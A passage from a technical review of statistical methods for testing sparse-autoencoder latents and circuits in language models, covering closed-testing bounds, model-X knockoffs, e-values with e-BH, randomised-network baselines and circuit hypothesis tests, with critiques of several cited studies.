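With 16,000 latents there are far too many sets to test one by one. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, give an exact shortcut for the Simes test, which rejects a set of k latents if, for some i, its i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/k. If h is the size of the largest set that closed testing does not reject, then the number of real findings in a chosen set S is at least

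$$d(S)=\max_{1\le u\le |S|}\Big(1-u+\big|\{i\in S: h\,p_i\le u\alpha\}\big|\Big).$$

Suppose the researcher chooses 40 latents that all seem to respond to weapons. Of these, 30 have p-values of 0.00001, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.196 on 500 prompts, and no other latent shows any sign of being related to refusal. None of the 30 passes a Bonferroni correction individually, because that requires a p-value below about 0.000003. With h = 15,973 and u = 4, the formula requires only p ≤ 0.0000125, which all 30 meet, so d(S) = 1 − 4 + 30 = 27. The researcher can claim with 95% confidence that at least 27 of the 40 latents are related to refusal.

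Like the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the Simes test requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis* (Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues, 2020) uses permutations to compute similar bounds. These bounds adapt to the correlations in the data, which increases their power.

People have disagreed about whether such bounds are useful for large problems. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) praised the approach but warned that its power declines as the number of hypotheses grows into the hundreds. Goeman and colleagues later proved that, with a minimal amount of signal, the average power to detect each real effect does not vanish as the number of hypotheses grows. The bounds can be strong for a large group of latents with many moderate effects, but for a single latent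 they are only slightly better than Bonferroni. The number of real findings they guarantee in a set is never larger than the number of hypotheses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would reject there.

Brain imaging researchers use these bounds to fix a weakness of cluster tests. As *Selective inference for fMRI cluster-wise analysis* explains, rejecting a cluster's null hypothesis shows only that at least one of its voxels is active, so a larger cluster tells us less about where the activity is. Likewise, a significant cluster of 500 latents might contain anywhere from 1 to 500 related latents.

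All-resolutions inference gives a lower limit on the share of active voxels in any region, however the researcher chose it. In *Adaptive Cluster Thresholding with Spatial Activation Guarantees Using All-resolutions Inference* (2022), Chen, Goeman and colleagues let the researcher set the limit first and then find the clusters that meet it, such as those in which at least 70% of the voxels are active. The researcher can change the percentage after seeing the results. On their two datasets, the algorithm found such clusters in less than a second. *Cluster extent inference revisited* (2022) shows that the standard cluster test is a special case of all-resolutions inference, so it can also give a lower limit for any region.

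For example, in *hicream*, a method for comparing maps of contacts within the genome, a limit of 0.875 for a cluster means the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 87.5% of the cluster's pixels truly differ between the two conditions.

These bounds would also solve the problem of an unrelated latent joining a cluster because it resembles a related one. The hypotheses concern individual latents, so clustering can't change them, even if the researcher uses the refusal labels to form the clusters. But the list of latents and the definition of refusal must both be fixed before anyone looks at the results. The bounds also count related latents without measuring how strongly they are related, so the correlations of the chosen latents remain inflated.

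### Choosing a method for 500 prompts and 16,000 latents

If the search can run as a program, repeating it in every shuffle is probably the best default, because it uses all 500 prompts and needs few assumptions. Splitting is better when a person has read labelled examples or when the size of the correlation matters. Simultaneous bounds suit claims about groups of latents. Conditioning is the hardest to justify for SAE latents, since the methods for clusters rely on a normal model. (Knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that serve as controls, offer another approach when the aim is to control the FDR.)

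| Method | Result in this case | What it supports | Main cost | Suitable step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search in every shuffle | A latent passes with a correlation of about 0.21, or less if latents are correlated | A claim about each latent that passes | The whole search must run hundreds of times | Ranking latents, choosing a layer, fitting a probe |
| Split the prompts | 20 chosen latents need a correlation of 0.19 on 250 prompts | A claim about each latent that passes, and unbiased correlations if all 20 are reported | Detects a true correlation of 0.25 about 65% of the time instead of 85% | Choosing or naming latents after reading labelled texts |
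| Condition on the selection | A winner with a z-score of 4.8 has a p-value of 0.016 or 0.38, depending on the runner-up | A claim about the selected latent or pair of clusters | Requires a model of the noise and an exact selection rule | Comparing activations between clusters of prompts |
| Bound every selection | At least 27 of 40 chosen latents are related to refusal | Claims about any number of sets, chosen in any way | Doesn't identify which latents are related | Describing a group of latents with a common theme |

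## Knockoffs and sequential tests applied to sparse-autoencoder features

If ten latents all respond to angry language, each will correlate with negative film reviews, and testing each latent separately on enough text will reject all ten null hypotheses. A researcher may instead want to know which of the ten carry information that the others lack. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs for this purpose. The method controls the false discovery rate (FDR), not the family-wise error rate (FWER).

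### Synthetic copies as controls

The null hypothesis for latent j is that Y is independent of X_j given all the other latents:

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}.$$

A permutation test has a different null, which is that Y and X_j are independent when we ignore the other latents. If a latent correlates with refusal only because it resembles another latent, this null is false but the knockoff null is true. In the exclusive-or example, each latent is independent of refusal on its own but matters once we know the other, so both permutation nulls are true and both knockoff nulls are false.

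If two latents always have the same activity, neither adds information about refusal beyond what the other provides, so both null hypotheses are true even if the pair perfectly predicts refusal.

To test these hypotheses, the researcher makes a synthetic copy of every latent, called a knockoff, without looking at Y. The copies must be so faithful that swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. With two latents, each listed beside its knockoff, swapping only the second pair means that

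$$(X_1,\tilde X_1,\ X_2,\tilde X_2)\quad\text{and}\quad(X_1,\tilde X_1,\ \tilde X_2,X_2)$$

have the same distribution.

This is exchangeability between columns of the data table, whereas a permutation test needs exchangeability between rows. Shuffling a latent's values across prompts doesn't produce a valid knockoff, because the shuffled column no longer correlates with the other latents. Knockoffs also don't solve the problem of dependent prompts, since Candès and colleagues assume the rows are independent draws.

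The researcher then fits one model of Y to the originals and the knockoffs together, for example a regression with an L1 penalty, and computes

$$W_j=|b_j|-|\tilde b_j|,$$

where b_j is the weight of the original and b̃_j that of its knockoff. Swapping the two reverses the sign of W_j. If the null is true, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the data, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the W's, the signs for the true nulls behave like independent flips of a fair coin.

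The negative values therefore show roughly how many of the positive ones are due to chance. For a threshold t, let N₊(t) be the number of latents with W of at least t, and N₋(t) the number with W of −t or less. The knockoff+ procedure selects every latent with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest positive t for which

$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{N_+(t)}\le q$$

and q is the target FDR. For example, if 40 latents have W of at least 0.2 and three have W of −0.2 or less, the ratio at t = 0.2 is 4/40, which is just low enough for q = 0.1. Because of the added 1, the procedure can never select fewer than 1/q latents. At q = 0.1 it selects none or at least 10, and at q = 0.05 none or at least 20.

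The method requires no assumptions about how Y depends on the latents, but the researcher must know the latents' joint distribution. Candès and colleagues suggest using it when there is plenty of unlabelled data for learning that distribution, as there is for language models.

### The 129 sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar used an existing SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer and recorded their activations on 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

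The method must estimate how all the latents vary together, and this estimate is unstable when there are fewer sentences than latents. Enkhbayar therefore kept only the 512 latents with the highest mean activation. This filter doesn't use the labels, but it changes the hypotheses, because each null now conditions on 511 other latents instead of 32,767. A latent can then be a correct discovery only because it correlates with a predictive latent that the filter dropped.

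At q = 0.1, the threshold τ was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 latents passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent can also fail when the sample is too small or when another latent carries the same information. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, so more than 10% of the 129 could be false discoveries, although Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report 10% as the maximum.

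Enkhbayar regards the latents with the most negative W as actively misleading patterns. But about half of true nulls should have a negative W by chance, and the knockoff threshold relies on this.

The reported separation between the selected latents and the rest is also weak evidence, because W itself defined the two groups. The mean W of the selected latents was 5.40 times the mean absolute W of the rest. Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means in units of their standard deviation, was 1.79. If every W were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.0 and, by the same formula, a Cohen's d of about 2.7.

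The paper's classifier had an accuracy of 77.4% on the sentences used to train it. Enkhbayar says in one place that this classifier used only the selected latents, and in another that it used all 512 latents and their knockoffs. The difference matters because a classifier with many inputs can partly memorise its training labels. A least-squares classifier given 1,024 columns of random numbers would get about 72% of 4,096 random labels right, compared with about 57% for 129 columns. An L1 penalty would lower both figures, while choosing the 129 columns by their fit to the labels would raise the 57% figure. Enkhbayar reports no accuracy on new sentences, and even a high accuracy there would show only that the latents predict sentiment as a group, not that 90% of them were correctly selected.

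### Normal copies of sparse latents

The method for making the knockoff copies is exact only for normally distributed latents, although Enkhbayar claims that it doesn't assume normality. It combines the original latents linearly and adds normal noise, in amounts that make the means and covariances match. Candès and colleagues call such copies approximate when the latents aren't normal.

SAE latents are far from normally distributed. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of the sentences and exactly zero on the rest. Adding normal noise gives its copy small positive and negative values where the original is zero. This makes the two easy to tell apart, so swapping them changes the joint distribution.

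Candès and colleagues provide preliminary evidence, from simulations with artificial and real data, that the procedure still controls errors when the distribution is estimated. But it is easy to construct a case with sparse latents where it doesn't. Suppose latent 1 is active on 10% of texts, and latent 2 is active on 90% of those texts and no others. Their strengths when active vary independently, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The label is positive exactly when latent 1 is active.

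Latent 2 adds no information once latent 1 is known, so its null is true. But a linear regression gives the two latents weights of 0.52 and 0.37, because latent 2 helps indicate whether latent 1 is active. A true knockoff of latent 2 would also be active only on texts where latent 1 is active, so it would help just as much. A copy that matches only the covariances helps less, which makes W for latent 2 more likely to be positive than negative. Enough latents like this would push the FDR above its target.

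A researcher could keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a few chosen latents, and run the whole procedure on many such datasets to measure how often it selects latents that were not used to generate the labels.

The copies can also be too similar to the originals. Enkhbayar used the equal-correlation recipe, in which a single number s sets how far every copy departs from its original:

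$$s=\min\big(2\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma),\ 0.95\big).$$

Here Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the latents and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue. A latent with variance σ² has a correlation of 1 − s/σ² with its copy. If two latents are nearly collinear, some combination of them hardly varies, so λ_min is close to zero. Every latent then gets a copy almost identical to itself, including latents unrelated to that pair.

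Enkhbayar added 0.002 to each variance, so s couldn't fall below 0.004. At that value, a latent with a variance of 1 has a correlation of 0.996 with its copy, and the regression can barely distinguish the two. Candès and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the recipe has very low power when there are many variables. They recommend an optimisation that chooses a separate s for each variable.

Their version also rescales every variable to a variance of 1 first, whereas Enkhbayar only centred the latents. A single low-variance latent can therefore keep s small for all 512. Enkhbayar doesn't report s, so the 129 selections are hard to interpret. Perhaps s was large enough, or perhaps the originals outscored their copies because the copies fitted badly. The copies also contain random noise, and the experiments used only one random seed, so it's unclear how many of the 129 would be selected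 again with a different seed.

### E-values as winnings from a bet

Another approach, which doesn't require modelling the latents, is to ablate a latent (remove its contribution to the activations) and measure how the model's output changes. Each ablation is a new experiment, so the researcher can keep running more until the evidence is clear. But with ordinary p-values, stopping as soon as p ≤ 0.05 raises the false-positive rate above 5%.

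An e-value is a measure of evidence that does allow it. It is a non-negative quantity E whose mean is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes it as a bettor's wealth. Someone who stakes one dollar against a true null makes no profit on average, so a large profit is evidence that the null is false. By Markov's inequality,

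$$P(E\ge 1/\alpha)\le\alpha,$$

so rejecting when E is at least 20 gives a test at the 5% level.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that ablating a latent makes the correct answer less likely on at most half of all prompts. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of the current wealth on each new prompt. The wealth grows by half if the correct answer becomes less likely and halves otherwise. Under the null, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average, whatever happened before. If ablation makes the correct answer less likely on 75% of prompts, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 23 prompts.

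The running wealth is called an e-process. Its value is an e-value whenever the researcher stops, even if they stop because the wealth has just reached a peak. By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so peeking doesn't invalidate the test.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a more general version for a score B_t between 0 and 1 that has mean m under the null:

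$$M_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big).$$

The bet λ_t can depend on all earlier results but not on B_t. The example above has m = 1/2 and λ_t = 1. Asiaee used such bets to measure how well proposed explanations of a network hold up under interventions, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than with simpler bounds. Asiaee also shows how a researcher can favor interventions that look likely to expose a failure, by drawing each one with a known probability and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This makes some adaptive data collection valid, but not the informal kind where a person writes new prompts while watching a latent.

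### Many e-values at once

Wang and Ramdas (2020) adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. Their e-BH procedure sorts K latents by e-value from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and rejects the null hypotheses for the first k latents.

The proof takes only a few lines. If the procedure makes R rejections, every rejected latent has E_j ≥ K/(αR), which is the same as 1/R ≤ αE_j/K. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the share of false findings, so

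$$\text{share of false findings}\ \le\ \sum_{j\ \text{null}}\frac{\alpha E_j}{K}.$$

Each E_j in the sum has a mean of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. This holds however the latents are correlated, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. For p-values, the standard correction that allows any correlation divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 5.1 for 89 latents.

The drawback of e-BH is lower power. With 89 latents and α = 0.05, a single rejection requires an e-value of at least 1,780. For a normal test statistic, even an e-value tuned perfectly to the data reaches that only at 3.87 standard deviations, where a one-sided p-value would be about 0.00005. Bonferroni would reject at a p-value about ten times as large. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's FDR is often far below its target in practice, which means fewer discoveries.

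When there are many latents, stopping at any time is also subject to a condition. Suppose the researcher stops all the tests because of the results for latent A. The e-value for latent B is then valid only if A's past results don't help predict B's next result beyond what B's own bets already account for. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the FDR guarantee can otherwise fail, and gives a condition that prevents this. For ablations on a fixed network, drawing each prompt independently is enough, because past results then don't help predict the next one. Running through the prompts template by template could break the condition, since a result for latent A might reveal which template is in use.

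### Six latents in GPT-2 small

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a workshop poster from July 2026, Khera tested whether each latent was causally necessary, meaning that the model's behaviour suffers when the latent is missing. Khera compared the behaviour with and without ablation on the same prompts, turned the paired results for each latent into an e-process, and applied e-BH to all the latents.

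On a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target of 0.05, and it recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects. Ten runs are weak evidence about the error rate, because the result is compatible with a 26% chance of a false discovery in each run. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason for confidence. The result mainly suggests that the implementation works and that e-BH is cautious.

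Khera then tested the language model GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In this task the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The procedure recovered six of 89 candidate latents at a target of 0.05. Five have published interpretations that fit the structure of the task. Knockoffs with a normal model recovered none on the same data.

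How far the six can be trusted depends on how Khera chose the 89, which the abstract doesn't explain. A widely used set of public SAEs for this model has 24,576 latents per layer, so the candidates were probably a small selection. If Khera chose latents that are active on these sentences, the choice is harmless, because ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Choosing them by their effects on separate prompts is also harmless. But if Khera used the same ablation results to choose the candidates and compute the e-values, the test must account for all the latents that could have been chosen.

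Wang and Ramdas give a simple correction for that case. After any selection from K hypotheses, running e-BH on the selected set S at level α|S|/K still controls the FDR. For six rejections among 89 candidates, each e-value must be at least 297. If the 89 were selected from 24,576, the requirement rises to 81,920. Because wealth grows exponentially with the number of prompts, meeting this requirement in the betting example with a 75% success rate takes about 87 prompts per latent instead of 44, which is a small burden when prompts are easy to obtain.

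The candidates' origin also matters for the interpretations. If most of the 89 already had descriptions related to names and sentence structure, finding five such latents among six would not be surprising.

The comparison with knockoffs seems less informative than it looks. If Khera used knockoff+ with the same target of 0.05, it could only have selected none or at least 20 of the 89 latents. If about six latents matter, knockoff+ is bound to do badly because it cannot select just six. Near-collinear latents and normally distributed copies that fit the data poorly could also have reduced its power.

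The two methods also test different hypotheses. Guo and colleagues give an example with two quantities that always have the same value, where the model's output depends only on the second. Applied to two latents, a correlation test would link both to the output. Knockoffs, if the copies were valid, would treat both as null, since neither adds information to the other. Ablation would find an effect only for the second. All three results would be correct, so a latent that passes one test and fails another doesn't show that either test is faulty. (What an ablation effect reveals about the network's mechanism is a separate matter.)

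### Testing clusters of latents

Both methods could be run on clusters of latents, and near-copies among the latents are a good reason to do so. For knockoffs, the null would be that Y is independent of a whole cluster given all the latents outside it. The swap property would have to hold only for whole clusters, so the knockoff copies could differ more from the originals despite the correlations within a cluster. W would compare the total weight of a cluster with that of its copy. At q = 0.1, the procedure would still report either no clusters or at least ten.

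Knockoffs produce no p-values, so they can't be used in Meinshausen's tree. Candès and colleagues describe a related method that does produce them, the conditional randomisation test. The researcher repeatedly redraws a latent from its distribution given the other latents, recomputes the test statistic each time, and ranks the original statistic among the results to get a p-value. The proof also holds if the researcher redraws a whole cluster of latents. The drawbacks are that the test requires thousands of model fits and, like knockoffs, knowledge of the latents' joint distribution.

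To get an e-value for a cluster of latents, the researcher can ablate the whole cluster at once and bet on the result. Another option is to average the e-values of the individual latents, which requires no new ablations. Wang and Ramdas point out that the average of several e-values is an e-value under any dependence. The two approaches can disagree. If either of two latents is enough to produce the answer, ablating one changes nothing, so the average stays low, but ablating both has a large effect. If two latents have opposite effects, ablating both may change nothing even though each matters.

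E-values also fit Meinshausen's rule directly, because 1/E is a valid p-value. The procedure would reject a cluster C, once it has rejected everything above C, when

$$E_C\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\alpha\,|C|}.$$

With 1,024 latents in clusters of 32 and α = 0.05, rejecting a cluster requires an e-value of 640, and rejecting a single latent requires 20,480. The researcher can stop at any time and still control the FWER. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a true null's wealth ever crosses its threshold is at most α|C|/m, and the proof adds up these chances over the topmost true hypotheses as before. This argument covers every stopping time, so it doesn't require e-BH's extra condition on what one latent's results reveal about another's.

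Nobody appears to have published either method on clusters of SAE latents. Enkhbayar lists as future work testing groups first and then refining within them, and Asiaee suggests using e-values to control the FDR in hierarchical searches through a network. The closest work is *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini et al., 2026), which looks for the effects of a treatment in data from a scientific trial. Its procedure tests SAE latents recursively, dividing the data into finer strata as it goes, to separate real effects from latents that are merely entangled with them. It uses neither knockoffs nor e-values, and it doesn't test a tree of clusters.

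## What a valid test of association leaves undecided about the network

Suppose a researcher clusters latents without using the labels, shuffles the labels only within topics, corrects for every test, and correctly concludes that a latent's activity is associated with refusal on prompts like the ones tested. This doesn't show that the network learned anything about refusal, because an untrained network can pass the same test.

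An untrained network has random weights, but different words still produce different activations in it. Some neurons will therefore respond differently to film reviews containing "terrible" than to reviews containing "wonderful". If a permutation test links such a neuron to sentiment, the result is not a false positive, because the neuron's activation and the review's sentiment are statistically dependent.

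### A random network that appears to detect sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with the language model BERT, using random rather than trained weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer's averages to their principal components. Some components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

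The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish photographs of people in social situations. They found apparent brain activity because they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The BERT demonstration deliberately omits this correction, and according to the paper, the individual correlations would probably not remain significant with it.

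Components of a random network might survive a multiple-testing correction in a larger sample. Suppose one component has a true correlation of 0.12 with sentiment, and the sample correlation is also 0.12. With 300 sentences, the p-value is about 0.04, which fails a correction for even two tests. With 3,000 sentences, it is below one in ten billion. The correction is designed to screen out associations due to chance, so it does not guard against a real one like this.

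The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

- Estimation error includes noise from limited data and missing corrections for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs, for example, when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it.

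Multiple-testing correction addresses only part of estimation error. The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch between measurement and claim.

### Testing against randomised networks

To find out whether training matters, the researcher can repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights. Let T measure how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

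$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised networks with } T\ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}.$$

This is the permutation formula with randomised networks in place of shuffled labels. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's T comes from the same distribution as the randomised networks' T. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test, with B = 100, to three kinds of probe.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
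|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Better than guessing at every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better than always choosing the commonest label | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Far better than guessing, even before the first layer | Significantly better by the final layers |

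The probe's accuracy is no evidence that BERT learned to process sentiment, since probes on random networks did about as well. But BERT may still have learned to do so. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a more demanding task might have separated trained from random networks.

In the third experiment, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through random layers. The test therefore measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings, which it would not do if the embeddings were randomised too.

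Other randomisations suit other claims. For example, randomly rotating a layer's activations suits claims about single neurons, because the rotation mixes neurons together. It is useless for testing probe accuracy, because an ordinary linear probe's weights can rotate to match, leaving the probe just as accurate.

Testing several layers still calls for the usual correction for multiple tests. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which is possible only with at least 239 randomised networks. The paper describes no correction across layers, so the significant result for parts of speech applies to each middle layer separately.

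### Why association doesn't determine the effect of an intervention

Researchers often look for a latent associated with a behaviour because they want to change the behaviour by steering or ablating the latent. Guo and colleagues prove that the association doesn't generally determine what such an intervention will do, even in a trained network.

Let H be the activations on a prompt and F(H) the model's output, such as the log-probability of its answer. The prompts show F only at activations that actually occur. Suppose the activations never vary in some direction ζ. Pick one observed activation x₁ and define a second function:

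$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1).$$

The added term is zero at every observed activation, because none of them differs from x₁ in the direction ζ. F and F_ζ therefore produce the same data, and so the same correlations, p-values and probe weights. But if an intervention moves the activations by u, the two functions' predictions differ by ζᵀu. If u has any component along ζ, we can make this difference any number by choosing ζ's length and sign. In that case, association data alone can't even determine whether the intervention raises or lowers the output.

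This matters less when the prompts are numerous and varied, because they leave fewer directions unexplored. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and each evaluation group had at most eleven prompts. Eleven activations can vary in at most ten directions, out of hundreds or thousands, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation.

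Fortunately, a researcher with access to the weights doesn't have to infer F from associations. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient of F, which predicts the effect of a small edit Δ:

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big].$$

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient-based prediction with one from a linear probe in four models, using the 1,755 prompts they had held out from selection. When ablating a single latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

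The probe's score is below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as a wrong direction. The probe read only the last token before the answer, and it predicted no change for the many latents that were never active there. So the low score doesn't mean that the probe usually predicts the opposite direction. But the probe was badly wrong about the size of the effect. For latents selected by a statistical importance test, the gradient typically predicted a steering effect only about 3–5% as large as the probe did.

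The importance test and the probe weight also usually fail to identify the latent with the largest effect on the network. In 28 comparisons across models and tasks, each candidate latent was steered by its maximum observed activation to find which had the largest effect. The gradient ranked that latent first in 16 comparisons, the importance test in three and the probe weight in one. However, the gradient describes only the effects of small edits, and its predictions were badly off for most latents when the steering was five times as strong.

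### When an ablation or steering experiment is independent evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a latent by its correlation with refusal, ablates it, and sees fewer refusals. The ablation adds evidence because it measures the effect of removing the latent, which the correlation doesn't measure. Selection may still bias the result, depending on how the researcher chose the latent and which prompts the ablation uses.

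Selection can exaggerate the effect of ablating a latent, but it can't create an apparent effect if the ablation changes nothing on any prompt. Suppose each of 10,000 latents has roughly normal activity over all possible refusals, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If a researcher picks the latent with the highest average activity over 100 refusals, that average will typically be about 1.4. If the effect of an ablation is proportional to the activity it removes, ablating this latent on the same 100 refusals will overstate its average effect over all refusals by about 40%.

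The problem is worse when the researcher selects latents by attribution, because attribution estimates the effect of an ablation. Suppose that ablating any of the 10,000 latents raises a refusal score on some prompts and lowers it on others, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 prompts, the largest average effect will typically be about 0.4 in size, or four standard errors from zero. If the attribution is accurate, ablating that latent on the same prompts will give roughly 0.4 again, with a p-value near 0.00006. This ablation only repeats the measurement that selected the latent, although it looks like causal confirmation. On new prompts, the effect would average zero.

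| How the researcher chose the latent | Prompts for the intervention | What the selection can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the labels | The same | Mainly the size of the effect |
| Attribution, or the best of many ablations | The same | Both the size of the effect and whether it seems to exist |
| Any method | New prompts from the same templates | Nothing for those templates, but the effect may not extend to others |
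| Any method | New prompts from new templates | Nothing |

Several recent studies keep selection and testing separate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) selects components on 1,000 prompts and uses 200 others to measure the effects of ablation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) rechecks a steering effect on eight prompts that were not used to identify the cluster of responses under study. On these prompts, 64.6% of responses fell in the cluster without steering, and none did with strong negative steering.

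*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter, using separate templates and words for calibration, selection, validation, test and confirmation. But its 32,000 prompts come from only ten templates. If the five stages share them equally, each stage has two, which gives little support for a claim about new templates.

When new prompts aren't available, the researcher can correct for having picked the best of K components. Asiaee points out that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic in this case, and suggests computing each interval at an error level of δ/K. For an effect between 0 and 1, a simple interval that allows for K components extends

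$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the estimate after n prompts. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, allowing for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small widens this from 0.030 to 0.047, a modest price for being able to report the best head honestly.

Even a fair estimate needs a comparison, because removing almost any active component changes the output a little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with one part kept at or near its random starting values. These did about as well as fully trained SAEs at predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and at making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

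The rest of each SAE was still trained on data, and the language model was an ordinary trained one, so interventions on these latents may have been useful. But if an SAE with largely random directions edits the model just as well, successful editing isn't evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Interpretability researchers also make claims about circuits, which are sets of components and connections (edges) that supposedly carry out a task together. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests three properties that a circuit should ideally have. First, the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the full model. Second, the performance of the network without the circuit should be independent of the original model's, which the paper checks with a permutation test. Third, every edge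 in the circuit should be necessary, which the paper tests edge by edge with a Bonferroni correction.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small networks passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks, one for repeating earlier text passed the last two tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the last. The other two, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. One was for identifying indirect objects (the task with Mary and John), and the other was for choosing a year later than a given one. Removing about 20% of the edges from the first and about 50% from the second had little effect on how well they matched the model.

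A circuit passes the first two tests if they *fail* to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

They also used less demanding tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. But with one method of removal, removing either of the two circuits in GPT-2 small did more damage than removing the entire model. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to evaluate it.

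These tests take the circuit as given. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked how much the circuit depends on the prompts. Even when they computed causal effects exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. They also resampled the prompts and repeated the search. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was higher, at 0.790, with newly generated prompts, so resampling may exaggerate the instability.

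Asiaee later changed prompts to disrupt GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification, then measured how much of that performance different sets of attention heads restored. Thirteen heads restored 97.2% and three heads restored 96.4%. These estimates are precise, but they don't establish which set of heads is "the" circuit. Such estimates can also depend heavily on the intervention. In another experiment, Asiaee replaced the values of randomly chosen internal units in an image classifier with their values from another image, and did the same in a simplified version of the classifier. The two classifiers agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, and 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

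More data can't resolve the ambiguity when a network has several routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

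A different intervention does help. If X is 0 and the researcher sets B to 1, the real network outputs 1, while an explanation with only A predicts 0. Setting A to 1 likewise rules out the explanation with only B. In a large network, though, researchers may not know in advance which interventions will tell the explanations apart.

### Defensible choices that lead to different circuits

A circuit also depends on choices that reasonable researchers make differently, such as how to remove a component and how to score the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured the effects of these choices for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale preregistered the plan and took every option from a published implementation. After one search method failed to run, 15,840 combinations of choices remained, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit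 into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, was that the behaviour was due to early layers and many components. The next, from 28.5%, was that it was due to late layers and few components.

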